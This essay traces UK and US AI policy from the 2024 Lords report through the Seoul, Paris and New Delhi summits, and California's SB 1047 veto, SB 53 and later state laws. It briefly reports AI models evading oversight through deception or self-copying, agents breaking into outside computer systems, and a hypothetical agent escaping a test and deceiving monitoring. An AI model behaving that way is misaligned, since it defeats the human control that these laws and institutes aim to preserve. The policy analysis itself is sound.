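On 2 February 2024 the Communications and Digital Committee of the House of Lords, the unelected chamber of Parliament, criticised the priorities Sunak had set. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), drew on 41 expert witnesses and more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee concluded that fears of existential risk "are exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities".

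The committee treated catastrophic risk separately from extinction and was much less dismissive of it. It roughly defined a catastrophe as more than 1,000 deaths in Britain or financial damage above £10 billion, a much lower bar than extinction. It thought such a disaster unlikely within three years but could not rule it out. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, told the committee that catastrophic AI risks, unlike pandemics, had no agreed warning signs. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and told the new AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the pathways to catastrophe and the warning signs "as an immediate priority".

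The committee also wanted mandatory safety tests for models that were both high-risk and high-impact, because "relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve". This was tougher than anything governments had agreed at Bletchley. The committee's members could believe that talk of extinction was a distraction and still ask for more protection against catastrophe.

The committee called it "highly likely" that no existential risk would materialise within a decade, which was more confident than its evidence allowed. Phil Blunsom, chief scientist at the AI company Cohere, had told the committee he saw no strong existential risk from large language models. But Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, had said he could not be certain that researchers would need more than 20 years to develop the abilities AI still lacked, particularly making and carrying out long-term plans.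 By 2026 AI agents were breaking into outside computer systems on their own. That is far from extinction, but AI seems to have gained the missing abilities sooner than the committee expected.

The committee's "more immediate priorities" only partly concerned present harms. It mainly complained that ministers had "pivoted too far towards a narrow focus on high-stakes AI safety" and were neglecting commercial opportunities. It wanted more computing power, more skilled workers and more support for companies that grow out of university research. Among near-term risks, it put cyberattacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation first, followed by discrimination and data protection. So when the peers warned about distraction, they were at least as worried about growth as about people AI had already harmed. The later summits moved in the same direction.

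### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

South Korea and Britain held the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. They added innovation and inclusion to safety as official goals, and leaders described the three as related. But officials were more specific about catastrophic risk than they had been at Bletchley. In a joint statement, ministers named models that could help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and models that might evade human oversight by deception or by copying themselves. They agreed to work on thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model would pose severe risks without mitigation, and hoped to have proposals ready for the next summit.

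Sixteen companies made a similar promise in Seoul. The promise was voluntary, and each company would set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. Each would also publish a safety framework, and would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. Most have since published a framework.

The Seoul ministers also spoke of guarding against the "full spectrum" of AI risks, the phrase Harris had used in London. Their text therefore covered present harms as well as the work on severe risks, with innovation as a third aim.

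France held the third summit in Paris in February 2025, with India as co-chair, and dropped "safety" from the name, calling it the AI Action Summit. Its five themes were AI in the public interest, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance. Safety came under trust. Anne Bouverot, the French president's envoy for the summit, said beforehand that the organisers did not want to talk only about risks, because there were also real opportunities.

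About 60 countries, including China and India, signed the final statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. They commended the two earlier summits and took note of the companies' commitments, but did not mention weapons or loss of control. The statement did not include the thresholds that ministers had hoped to propose by then. It instead listed wider access to AI, thriving innovation, good effects on labour markets, and environmental sustainability. The signatories also promised to keep working on the risks to reliable information.

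Some of this concerns present harms, such as disinformation and the loss of jobs to automation. But there was almost nothing specific for the mortgage applicant or the wrongly arrested man from earlier debates. Investment was much more prominent. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and von der Leyen said the EU aimed to mobilise €200 billion.

The American delegation rejected the emphasis on safety outright. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). He wanted to talk about opportunity, warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and cautioned allies against partnerships with authoritarian governments, an obvious reference to China. He did not argue for focusing on discrimination or deepfakes instead.

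The United States and Britain both refused to sign. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. By this account, Britain found the text too weak on serious dangers, nearly the opposite of Vance's complaint. But Britain may also have had other reasons, since it refused at the same time as the United States, when it wanted good relations with the new American administration.

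India held the fourth meeting in New Delhi in February 2026 and called it the AI Impact Summit. The hosts concentrated on spreading the benefits of AI, particularly to poorer countries. Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for AI to be democratised so that it would include and empower people in the global South. In the final declaration, governments supported wider access to computing resources, AI for economic growth and social good, training for workers, and scientific cooperation. Security and trust remained one of seven themes, presented mostly as a condition for people to adopt AI and benefit from it.

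Leading developers also made new voluntary commitments there to publish anonymised information on how people use their systems and to improve tests in more languages and cultural settings. The language tests could reduce a present harm, since a model tested mainly in English may give a Tamil speaker worse medical advice. However, they do much less to address catastrophic risk than the Seoul thresholds.

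The American delegation endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which imposed no obligations. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the summit that the United States completely rejected global governance of AI, and he promoted exports of American AI to the countries present.

| Summit text | Catastrophic risk | Present harms | Growth and access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | "Catastrophic" harm named; joint agenda on frontier risks | Called urgent but left mostly to other forums | Support for a pro-innovation approach |
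| Seoul, May 2024 | Weapons and evasion of oversight named; work on thresholds promised | Included in the "full spectrum" of risks | Innovation and inclusion made goals beside safety |
| Paris, February 2025 | No particular danger named; thresholds absent | Work, sustainability and disinformation | Main theme, with large investments announced alongside |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | No particular danger named | Little, mostly through training and inclusion | Main theme, especially access for poorer countries |

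Catastrophic risk lost ground between the Seoul and Paris summits, mostly to investment and innovation. The clearest case is the joint work on thresholds, a catastrophic-risk measure that governments had agreed to pursue but that disappeared from the next summit's text. The hosts gave opportunity as their reason for changing the agenda, and Vance gave the same reason for dismissing safety. There is little sign that concern for present harms caused the measure to lapse.

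Access to AI is harder to classify. A farmer in Bihar who can't get advice in her own language has a real grievance, but lacking AI is not a harm caused by AI. An Indian official could reasonably care more about access than about safety thresholds for a few American and Chinese companies. Here a present problem did take priority over catastrophic risk, but it was different from the harms that Harris and the Bletchley critics described.

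### A safety institute becomes a security institute

The AI Safety Institute, which Sunak launched at Bletchley, has lasted longer than most summit promises. A November 2023 ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website says the institute's work covers all the risks of AI, from "social harms including bias and misinformation" to loss of control. At the summit, leading companies agreed to work with the institute on testing their models before release.

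Peter Kyle, technology secretary in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit ended. The UK government wrote in its press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on the use of AI for chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

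In the same release Kyle said the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected priorities "that they have always focused on", in a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025). This is hard to reconcile with the 2023 statement, in which ministers had included bias by name, and eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* called the exclusion a significant departure from the original mandate. Both accounts could be partly true. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, also said its focus had been on security from the start, so Kyle may have removed a subject from its remit on which its scientists had done little work. It is therefore uncertain how much research on bias stopped.

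Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons committee on science and technology, that his own department would continue to deal with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance. The organisers of the Bletchley summit had also argued, 15 months earlier, that bias could be left to other processes.

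The argument is weaker for the institute than it was for a two-day summit. The institute's staff can examine leading models before they are released, which a funding competition doesn't allow. If a new model gives worse career advice to women, the institute is well placed to notice before millions of people use it. Its scientists might still have little to add to what universities can find out after release, and any time they spend on career advice takes time away from work on bioweapons risks. The government was choosing between the two, but it described the choice as no change.

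This was displacement in the opposite direction. Ministers removed a present harm from an institution's remit and gave "the most serious risks" as the reason for its narrower focus. This is better evidence for the distraction claim than Bletchley, because the institution already had responsibility for a present harm that it could lose.

The institute still covered some present harms, however. Kyle gave it a new criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry. The team's work included AI-generated images of child sexual abuse, which already have identifiable victims. The government kept the present harms that police can investigate as crimes and removed the one for which an employer, a bank or a public office is most likely to be responsible.

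Kyle said the change brought the institute into line with public expectations. Others saw Washington's influence. Fortune (2025) described his message as very similar to Vance's in Paris, and the government announced the change and a partnership with the American company Anthropic in the same press release. Bias and freedom of speech were also the two subjects on which American conservatives most distrusted AI safety work. The timing makes American influence a plausible explanation, but an official could have wanted a narrower institute for its own sake.

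Kyle made growth part of the public case, telling Axios that AI was something "to supercharge, not suppress". But he still took catastrophic risk seriously. In his letter to Onwurah, he cited an international scientific report led by Yoshua Bengio and warned that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them. He wrote that Britain must not ignore these dangers.

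*Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, in The Independent, reported that Michael Birtwistle was "deeply concerned". He worked at the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that had criticised Bletchley's narrow focus. The Trump administration narrowed its own AI institute in much the same way that June. Within four months, the two governments that had started the first such institutes had both dropped discrimination from the institutes' work and kept weapons and cyberattacks.

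### Britain in 2026

The institute tests models and advises ministers, but it cannot compel a company to submit a model or delay a release. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to bring in binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Neither these rules nor the Lords committee's mandatory tests were in place by the autumn of 2026.

On 14 September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator, citing severe risks to human rights. Amnesty and the unions had raised these kinds of harm before Bletchley, and ministers had left them to existing regulators. A comprehensive bill could also cover dangerous capabilities, as the EU's AI Act does, but the committee's case for a law did not depend on a forecast of catastrophe.

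Later that month, several heads of state issued a joint call for control of frontier models. In *We must pressure AI companies* (2026), Brakel, the Future of Life Institute's policy director, responded by demanding immediate limits on recursive self-improvement. Three AI governance groups made a similar demand in AI Safety Connect's *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026). They wrote that loss of control was not the only risk and listed "systematic human rights violations" and the manipulation of children alongside threats to national security. Their statement shows that people can ask for the strictest limits on frontier development without leaving out present harms. It doesn't show that the Bletchley critics had changed their minds, because these groups were already worried about advanced AI.

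The government's own plans leaned towards security. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, promised amendments to a cyber security bill already before Parliament. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the amendments would deal with "loss-of-control" risks, including how organisations report serious incidents and near misses. Narayan also announced that the institute had resumed testing frontier models, among them Google's Gemini 4 Argon. This testing is Britain's main protection against dangerous models, and it had stopped when the Trump administration blocked access for testers outside the United States.

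Narayan told his audience, "We will legislate wherever necessary." Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute replied that his plans contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. She noted that the duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services, who would be the victims, and not to AI companies. Her organisation, which had complained in 2023 that Bletchley focused too narrowly on frontier AI, now complained that the government's measures on frontier AI were too weak. This suggests that the summit's critics did not simply want officials to ignore the subject.

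The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports an additional £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a national laboratory to detect and track biological threats. The institute's American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's annual budget, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

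At the end of November, the AI Security Institute's directors warned in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* also quotes them as saying there is "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. At Bletchley, the group on loss of control had described existing systems as relatively easy to control.

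Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, read out their conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20, the group of large economies that Britain would lead in 2027. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four principles: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and public confidence that AI is a force for good. Discrimination is not among them, though independent checks could include it.

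To support his case, Burnham cited a cyberattack that had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. He said AI tools had helped the attackers. He treated the attack as a warning of something worse, whereas Harris had spoken of present harms as dangers in their own right. He hoped leaders would sign the compact at their summit in November 2027, but conceded that the world could not wait until then to act.

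## California's SB 1047 veto and the laws that followed

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed binding safety duties on the few companies that build the most powerful AI models. Britain's new Labour government had just promised a similar law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. Eight members of Congress had asked him to, partly because they thought the bill ignored harms such as deepfakes. Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to concern about present harms displacing action on catastrophic risk, though Newsom also had economic reasons.

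### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, known as SB 1047. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), the main duties applied to any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Legislators wanted to prevent "critical harm", by which they meant chiefly:

- a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that causes mass casualties;
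- a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, that causes mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage;
- damage on the same scale by a model that acts with little human supervision and does something that would be a crime if a person did it.

SB 1047's definition of "critical harm" covered both misuse and loss of control, and a disaster far short of extinction could meet it. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find from sources other than the AI model.

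Under SB 1047, a laboratory planning to spend $150 million on computing power to train a model would first have had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test whether the model could cause critical harm. It would have had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol and give the state's attorney general the full one on request. After training, it would have had to run the tests and add safeguards, and it could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk remained. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked its compliance every year.

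If the laboratory broke these rules and the model killed someone, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power, or $15 million in this case, and up to 30 per cent for a repeat offence. These figures come from *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill that replaced SB 1047 a year later.

SB 1047's safety duties concerned only catastrophic risk, so they would not have helped a woman whose bank's software rated her lower because of her postcode, or a man whom police arrested after a false face-recognition match. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers and started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups.

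Supporters considered those duties modest. The *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and pointed out that companies would not need a licence.

### The letters from Congress

On 7 August, the day the professors sent their letter, Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, wrote to Wiener to oppose the bill. She called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and said it largely ignored "demonstrable AI risks", including misinformation, discrimination, non-consensual deepfakes, environmental damage and job losses (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties, but ample evidence that discrimination and misinformation were already a problem.

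Lofgren, who represents San Jose in Silicon Valley, also thought the science of testing was too immature to support legal duties. She warned that developers would stop releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify, if the law held them responsible for what strangers did with them, and that companies might incorporate elsewhere. She asked legislators to set the bill aside for further study. She did not ask Wiener to add duties on discrimination or deepfakes, which suggests that their omission was not her main objection.

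Wiener's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024) followed four days later. He wrote that, whatever people thought of "Terminator" scenarios, his bill dealt with "very tangible risks", such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the electric grid or the banking system. He also denied that it competed with work on immediate harms. He explained that California's legislators usually consider related proposals one by one, whereas Congress often combines them in one large package, so nobody expected a single bill to solve everything. The legislators had started the session with over 50 bills on AI, and some 30 were still under consideration. The nine he listed included bills on deepfake pornography, election deepfakes, labels for synthetic content and automated decisions. He added that some of the companies opposing SB 1047 also opposed some or all of the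 others.

On 15 August, Lofgren and seven other Californian Democrats in the House, including Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, wrote to Newsom asking him to veto SB 1047. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* quotes them repeating the contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks. They also warned of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit".

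That same day, an Assembly committee made the bill easier on companies. According to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*, Wiener accepted several changes that Anthropic had suggested. He dropped the plan for a new agency and placed the oversight board inside an existing one. Developers who wrongly certified a model as safe would no longer face perjury charges, and the attorney general could sue only if harm had occurred or was imminent.

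Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) acknowledged these improvements in a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August but still opposed the bill. They now complained that it put "speculative misuse" ahead of scams and non-consensual pornography. Their continued opposition is some evidence that this complaint was sincere. However, they also maintained their objections about open models and the state's economy, so their opposition doesn't show which reason mattered most to them.

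### The argument from demonstrable evidence

When Lofgren contrasted "hypothetical" risks with "demonstrable" ones, she was complaining both that nobody had yet used an AI model to cause mass casualties and that there was no established way to test whether a model could help someone do so.

The complaint that these harms had no precedent was accurate. In a joint letter asking Newsom for a veto, the technology trade association NetChoice (2024) went further and called them "entirely theoretical". Wiener's own office said that the bill would cover models substantially more powerful than any that existed that summer. But legislators who want to prevent a first disaster have to act before one happens. Under NetChoice's standard, they could not act against engineered epidemics until one had occurred.

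Officials can ask in advance for evidence of what models can do. Wiener cited Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who expected that advanced models would soon be able to create novel pathogens. The Assembly committee's 2025 analysis describes a classroom exercise at MIT in which students without specialised training questioned several chatbots. Within an hour they had the names of four potential pandemic pathogens, methods for making them, and advice on DNA suppliers that might not check orders. This is real evidence, but it is limited because the students made nothing, and following written instructions in a laboratory is much harder than obtaining them.

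The committee's more striking example concerned chemical weapons. In 2022 researchers changed an AI system for designing medicines to make it search for toxic molecules, and in six hours it produced 40,000 potential chemical warfare agents. This example is also more awkward for Wiener, because SB 1047 would not have covered the system, a specialised program that cost far less than $100 million to train.

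Lofgren also made the evidence look weaker than it was by calling the risks "existential". The bill covered harms involving mass casualties or $500 million of damage, which need not threaten humanity's survival. The NotPetya malware did far more damage than that in 2017, without AI. It was uncertain whether AI would make such attacks easier, but someone could think that quite likely while dismissing extinction altogether. Vestager had done something similar in 2023, when she judged the risk of extinction to be small and said nothing about lesser catastrophes.

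Lofgren's complaint about testing was stronger. If a laboratory can't tell whether its model would help someone make a weapon, a duty to test protects nobody and exposes the laboratory to lawsuits. She also objected that Wiener had tied legal liability to guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology had not yet issued. Wiener replied that the institute had published a detailed draft and that leading companies had already promised such assessments, to the White House and at the Seoul summit. He wrote that legislators would never pass anything if they insisted on complete clarity first. His reply seems mostly right, because the bill required reasonable care rather than certainty, though a draft is a weak basis for penalties in the tens of millions of dollars.

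Lofgren and Eshoo did want to reduce one catastrophic risk, but in another way. They proposed federal rules on the physical tools needed to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders, which would stop some attackers regardless of which model they had used. This approach would not help against cyberattacks or loss of control, because neither depends on a physical ingredient that rules could restrict.

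The Assembly committee took up the same difficulty in 2025 under the name "evidence dilemma", a term from the international scientific report that Bengio led. Rules based on limited evidence may prove useless or unnecessary, while waiting for better evidence may leave society unprepared if AI capabilities suddenly jump. The dilemma has no general solution, but acting too early is easier to correct, because a state can repeal a testing rule that turns out to be pointless.

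### Newsom's veto message

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted more of Wiener's case than the members of Congress had. He disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve, and wrote that California "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that a California-only law might well be justified.

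Newsom's main objection was that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. He said it did not consider whether a system worked in "high-risk environments", made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. France, Germany and Italy had made much the same argument about the EU's AI Act ten months earlier.

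Two of Newsom's criteria, critical decisions and sensitive data, are good signs of a present harm, such as an unfair credit score. His third, "high-risk environments", is broader and might include a power station. But SB 1047 was about catastrophic risk, and his criteria, like the EU's original risk tiers, would miss somebody who asks a general chatbot for advice on a pathogen.

Newsom also exaggerated the bill's burden on basic functions. A company that used a large model to correct spelling would not have had to test anything, because the bill's duties fell on the developer, who would have assessed the model as a whole.

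Newsom's case was stronger when he warned that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. The drug-design program supports his point about smaller models. But that is a reason to add some small models to the law, and it does little to justify leaving out the large ones. Senator Scott Wiener complained in his office's response, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, that the governor thought the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are compatible, since a rule can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But a law that addressed both would have needed a way to recognise dangerous models directly, and Newsom didn't offer one.

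Before criticising SB 1047 in his veto message, Newsom listed the subjects of other AI bills the legislature had sent him that year, including deepfakes, misinformation, privacy and workplace disruption. He later said he had signed over a dozen bills on "specific, known risks" in 30 days. Tony Samp, a lawyer quoted by Roll Call, counted 17. Newsom presented the signed bills as the product of work "rooted in science and fact" and faulted SB 1047 for lacking that basis, but he did not write that deepfakes were more urgent than bioweapons.

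Newsom's wording also suggests that he or his staff had read Lofgren's letter. In it she said she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Newsom used the same words to describe the guidance that federal scientists were preparing. This could be a coincidence, since the bill's opponents often used the word "demonstrable". If it isn't, the contrast between hypothetical and demonstrable risks had reached Newsom, and he found it useful.

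### Growth, and a discrimination bill that failed

Newsom had an obvious economic reason for caution. He began his message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that Meta, OpenAI and Nancy Pelosi opposed the bill. It also reports that Newsom had said earlier in the month that with such bills "it depends on who the last person on the call was". Industry lobbying is therefore a serious rival explanation of the veto.

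The strength of the economic argument depends on the company. A laboratory that spends $100 million on training and has already promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities would have lost little by having to keep that promise. Moving to Texas would not have exempted it, because the bill covered any developer that did business in California. Wiener recalled that people had also predicted companies would leave over the state's privacy law, and that this had not happened.

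The argument is much stronger for open models. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Roll Call that a developer who had tested a model properly could still be liable after someone else modified it. The bill limited this liability. The original developer did not have to be able to shut down copies it no longer controlled, and responsibility could pass to a person who spent more than $10 million adapting the model. But removing a model's safeguards may cost far less than that, which would have left the original developer exposed to liability. A cautious company might have stopped releasing its best models openly. Lofgren saw that as a loss to science and small firms, while someone worried about misuse might see it as a benefit.

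The fate of another bill, AB 2930, is one way to check whether concern for present harms was the stronger force that summer. The bill, by Democratic Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have required developers and users of automated decision tools to assess the tools' purpose, data and statistical soundness. Of the bills on Wiener's list, it would have done the most for people denied a job or a loan by an algorithm. It died in the Senate without a final vote at the end of August, a month before Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

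The failure of AB 2930, which would have put a continuing duty on ordinary employers and software firms, suggests that officials did not drop SB 1047 because they cared more about present harms. The bills that became law dealt mostly with deepfakes, labels and disclosure. Many of them targeted people who deceive or abuse others, or required companies to publish information. The British government made a similar division five months later, when its AI institute kept working on child abuse images and fraud but dropped its work on bias.

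By the four questions, SB 1047 was a catastrophic-risk measure, eight members of Congress cited present harms as a reason to oppose it, and Newsom vetoed it. He gave a similar reason, faulting the bill for ignoring whether an AI system involved critical decisions or sensitive data. But the laws on present harms did not replace SB 1047. They had their own sponsors and votes, and he could have signed them and SB 1047 together. Attention to present harms was probably one cause of the veto, though the lesser one, and that is enough to call it displacement.

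Lofgren's reaction to the veto supports this ranking. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024), she says rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data" and that Congress should handle the issue. She does not mention deepfakes or discrimination.

### What came back as SB 53

After the veto, Newsom set up a group of researchers to advise on a new law. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had founded an AI company and publicly opposed SB 1047. Fortune (2024) reported that Newsom wanted a future bill to focus only on AI in high-risk environments. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener used it to write SB 53. Newsom signed that bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. It was the first American statute directed mainly at catastrophic risk from AI.

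The Assembly committee's analysis allows a close comparison of the two bills.

| | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that train models with over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Those that use over 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for companies with revenue above $500 million |
| Harm to prevent | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, from one incident |
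| Safety plan | Must show reasonable care to avoid critical harm | Must explain the developer's own approach, which it must then follow |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | No ban on release |
| Ability to shut down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of computing cost, then 30 per cent | $1 million |

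SB 53 also kept CalCompute and whistleblower protections, and it required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. On paper, SB 1047 would have required developers to prevent a catastrophe, while SB 53 requires them to explain how they intend to prevent one. If a laboratory's tests show that its model could help make a weapon, SB 53 requires it to publish a summary of the results and of what it did about them. The laboratory may still release the model if its published plan allows it. It breaks the law if it ignores that plan or makes a misleading statement about the danger.

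Wiener first proposed a stricter version. Late amendments removed independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The committee says legislators made these changes to address the concerns of opponents, mainly business groups such as the Chamber of Progress. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone weakened the bill to give discrimination or deepfakes more attention.

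Another amendment limited some reportable incidents to those that cause actual harm. Developers must report a loss of control over a model as such only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. If an agent broke out of a test and into another company's servers but nobody was hurt, the developer would not have to report it on that ground. The developer might still have to report it if the agent had also deceived the developer's monitoring and thereby increased the risk of catastrophe.

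SB 53 is broader than the EU's rules in one respect, because it covers models that a company uses only internally. The EU's rules may not apply until a company puts a model on the market. Under SB 53, large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from these internal models. The public cannot see these reports, but officials may learn about a dangerous model months before its release, and a loss of control might happen during that time.

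SB 53 casts doubt on Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047. It still selects models by computing power, still leaves out small specialised ones, and still applies regardless of whether a customer uses a model for spelling or for medical decisions. If these faults were decisive in 2024, they should still have mattered in 2025. The bills differed mainly in their cost to companies and in the state's power to stop a release.

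A poorly targeted requirement to publish does less damage than one that can block a product, so Newsom could consistently accept the first and object to the second. He had also asked for evidence, and he now had a report by experts. The state's technology department must review the definitions every year and recommend changes to the legislature, which partly answers his complaint that a fixed threshold cannot keep pace with the technology. Even so, the law he finally signed left out sensitive data and critical decisions, the criteria that came from the debate on present harms.

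### Chatbots, dismissals and auditors

On 13 October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which regulates companion chatbots, programs that simulate a friend or lover. Parents had alleged that such chatbots encouraged their children to kill themselves. Operators must now have a procedure for responding when a user talks about suicide, and must tell users they are talking to a machine if they might otherwise think it is human. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

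On the same day, Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill to stop employers from relying only on software to discipline or dismiss someone. He shared the concern about harm to workers but thought the duty to notify them was too broad because it covered even harmless tools. He had made a similar objection a year earlier, when he wrote that SB 1047 applied strict standards to even the "most basic functions". In that fortnight he signed one bill on catastrophic risk and one on a present harm, and vetoed another on a present harm.

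The workplace bill returned in 2026 as SB 947. The state's labour federation sponsored it, and the California Chamber of Commerce argued that its vague definitions would cause trouble for employers, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. Newsom signed it on 30 September, the last possible day. He also signed measures that day that require employers to give written notice if AI is responsible for mass layoffs and bar them from using workers' biometric data to predict their emotions, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*. It is unclear why he accepted much of what he had refused in 2025. AI had since become a larger political issue, and he was about to leave office and had not ruled out a run for president.

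Three weeks earlier, on 9 September, he had signed two laws on AI auditors. Neither requires a developer to hire one, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, although CBS News headlined its report *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The CBS report quotes Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the laws, as saying that industry cannot "simply grade its own homework". Under AB 1405, from 2029 auditors must register with the state, keep their records for ten years and stay financially independent of the companies they examine. They may not check their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary official credential for organisations that meet further standards. A company may still want an audit, because having one can reduce its liability if its system does harm.

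These laws cover both present harms and catastrophic risk. They apply to audits of whether a company has the controls it needs to comply with state law, which could include SB 53's safety framework requirement or a rule for chatbots. One registry can therefore serve both kinds of audit, although auditors would need different skills for each.

California requires independent audits for child safety but not for catastrophic risk. SB 1119, which Newsom signed on 10 September, mandates child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets injured children or their parents sue. For catastrophic risk, Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required yearly audits, the audits planned for 2030 were removed from SB 53 before it passed, and the 2026 laws let companies choose whether to be audited. The state is stricter about a present harm here, most likely because bereaved parents could describe what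 had happened to their children, while supporters of frontier audits had to rely on predictions. There is no sign that legislators gave up one kind of audit to obtain the other.

On 18 September Newsom went further with an executive order that brought some of the auditing deadlines forward by about a year and asked experts how to strengthen existing law. According to Mondaq, the order also raises the possibility of placing credentialed auditors inside frontier companies and developing a "kill switch" that the government could verify. SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed two years earlier, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models from the start. SB 53 did not include this requirement, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025.

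### New York and Colorado

New York followed California in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed that June would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 would have. Hochul signed it on condition that legislators amend it to resemble SB 53. They removed the prohibition but kept the requirement that developers explain their safety practices, along with a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

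Colorado began with present harms, passing a law in May 2024 against algorithmic discrimination in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law had no rules on catastrophic risk. Its duties resembled those for high-risk systems under the EU's AI Act and applied to both the developers of the systems and the businesses that used them. They were due to start in February 2026, but legislators postponed them to the end of June after companies complained about the burden. Trump singled out the law in his December 2025 order against state AI rules.

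Colorado's law met resistance even though no frontier bill was competing with it for attention. AB 2930 and SB 7 failed in California for reasons that also had little to do with catastrophic risk. In all of these states, the type of harm a bill addressed was a poor predictor of whether it survived. Bills met the most resistance when they imposed continuing duties on many companies or gave officials the power to stop something.

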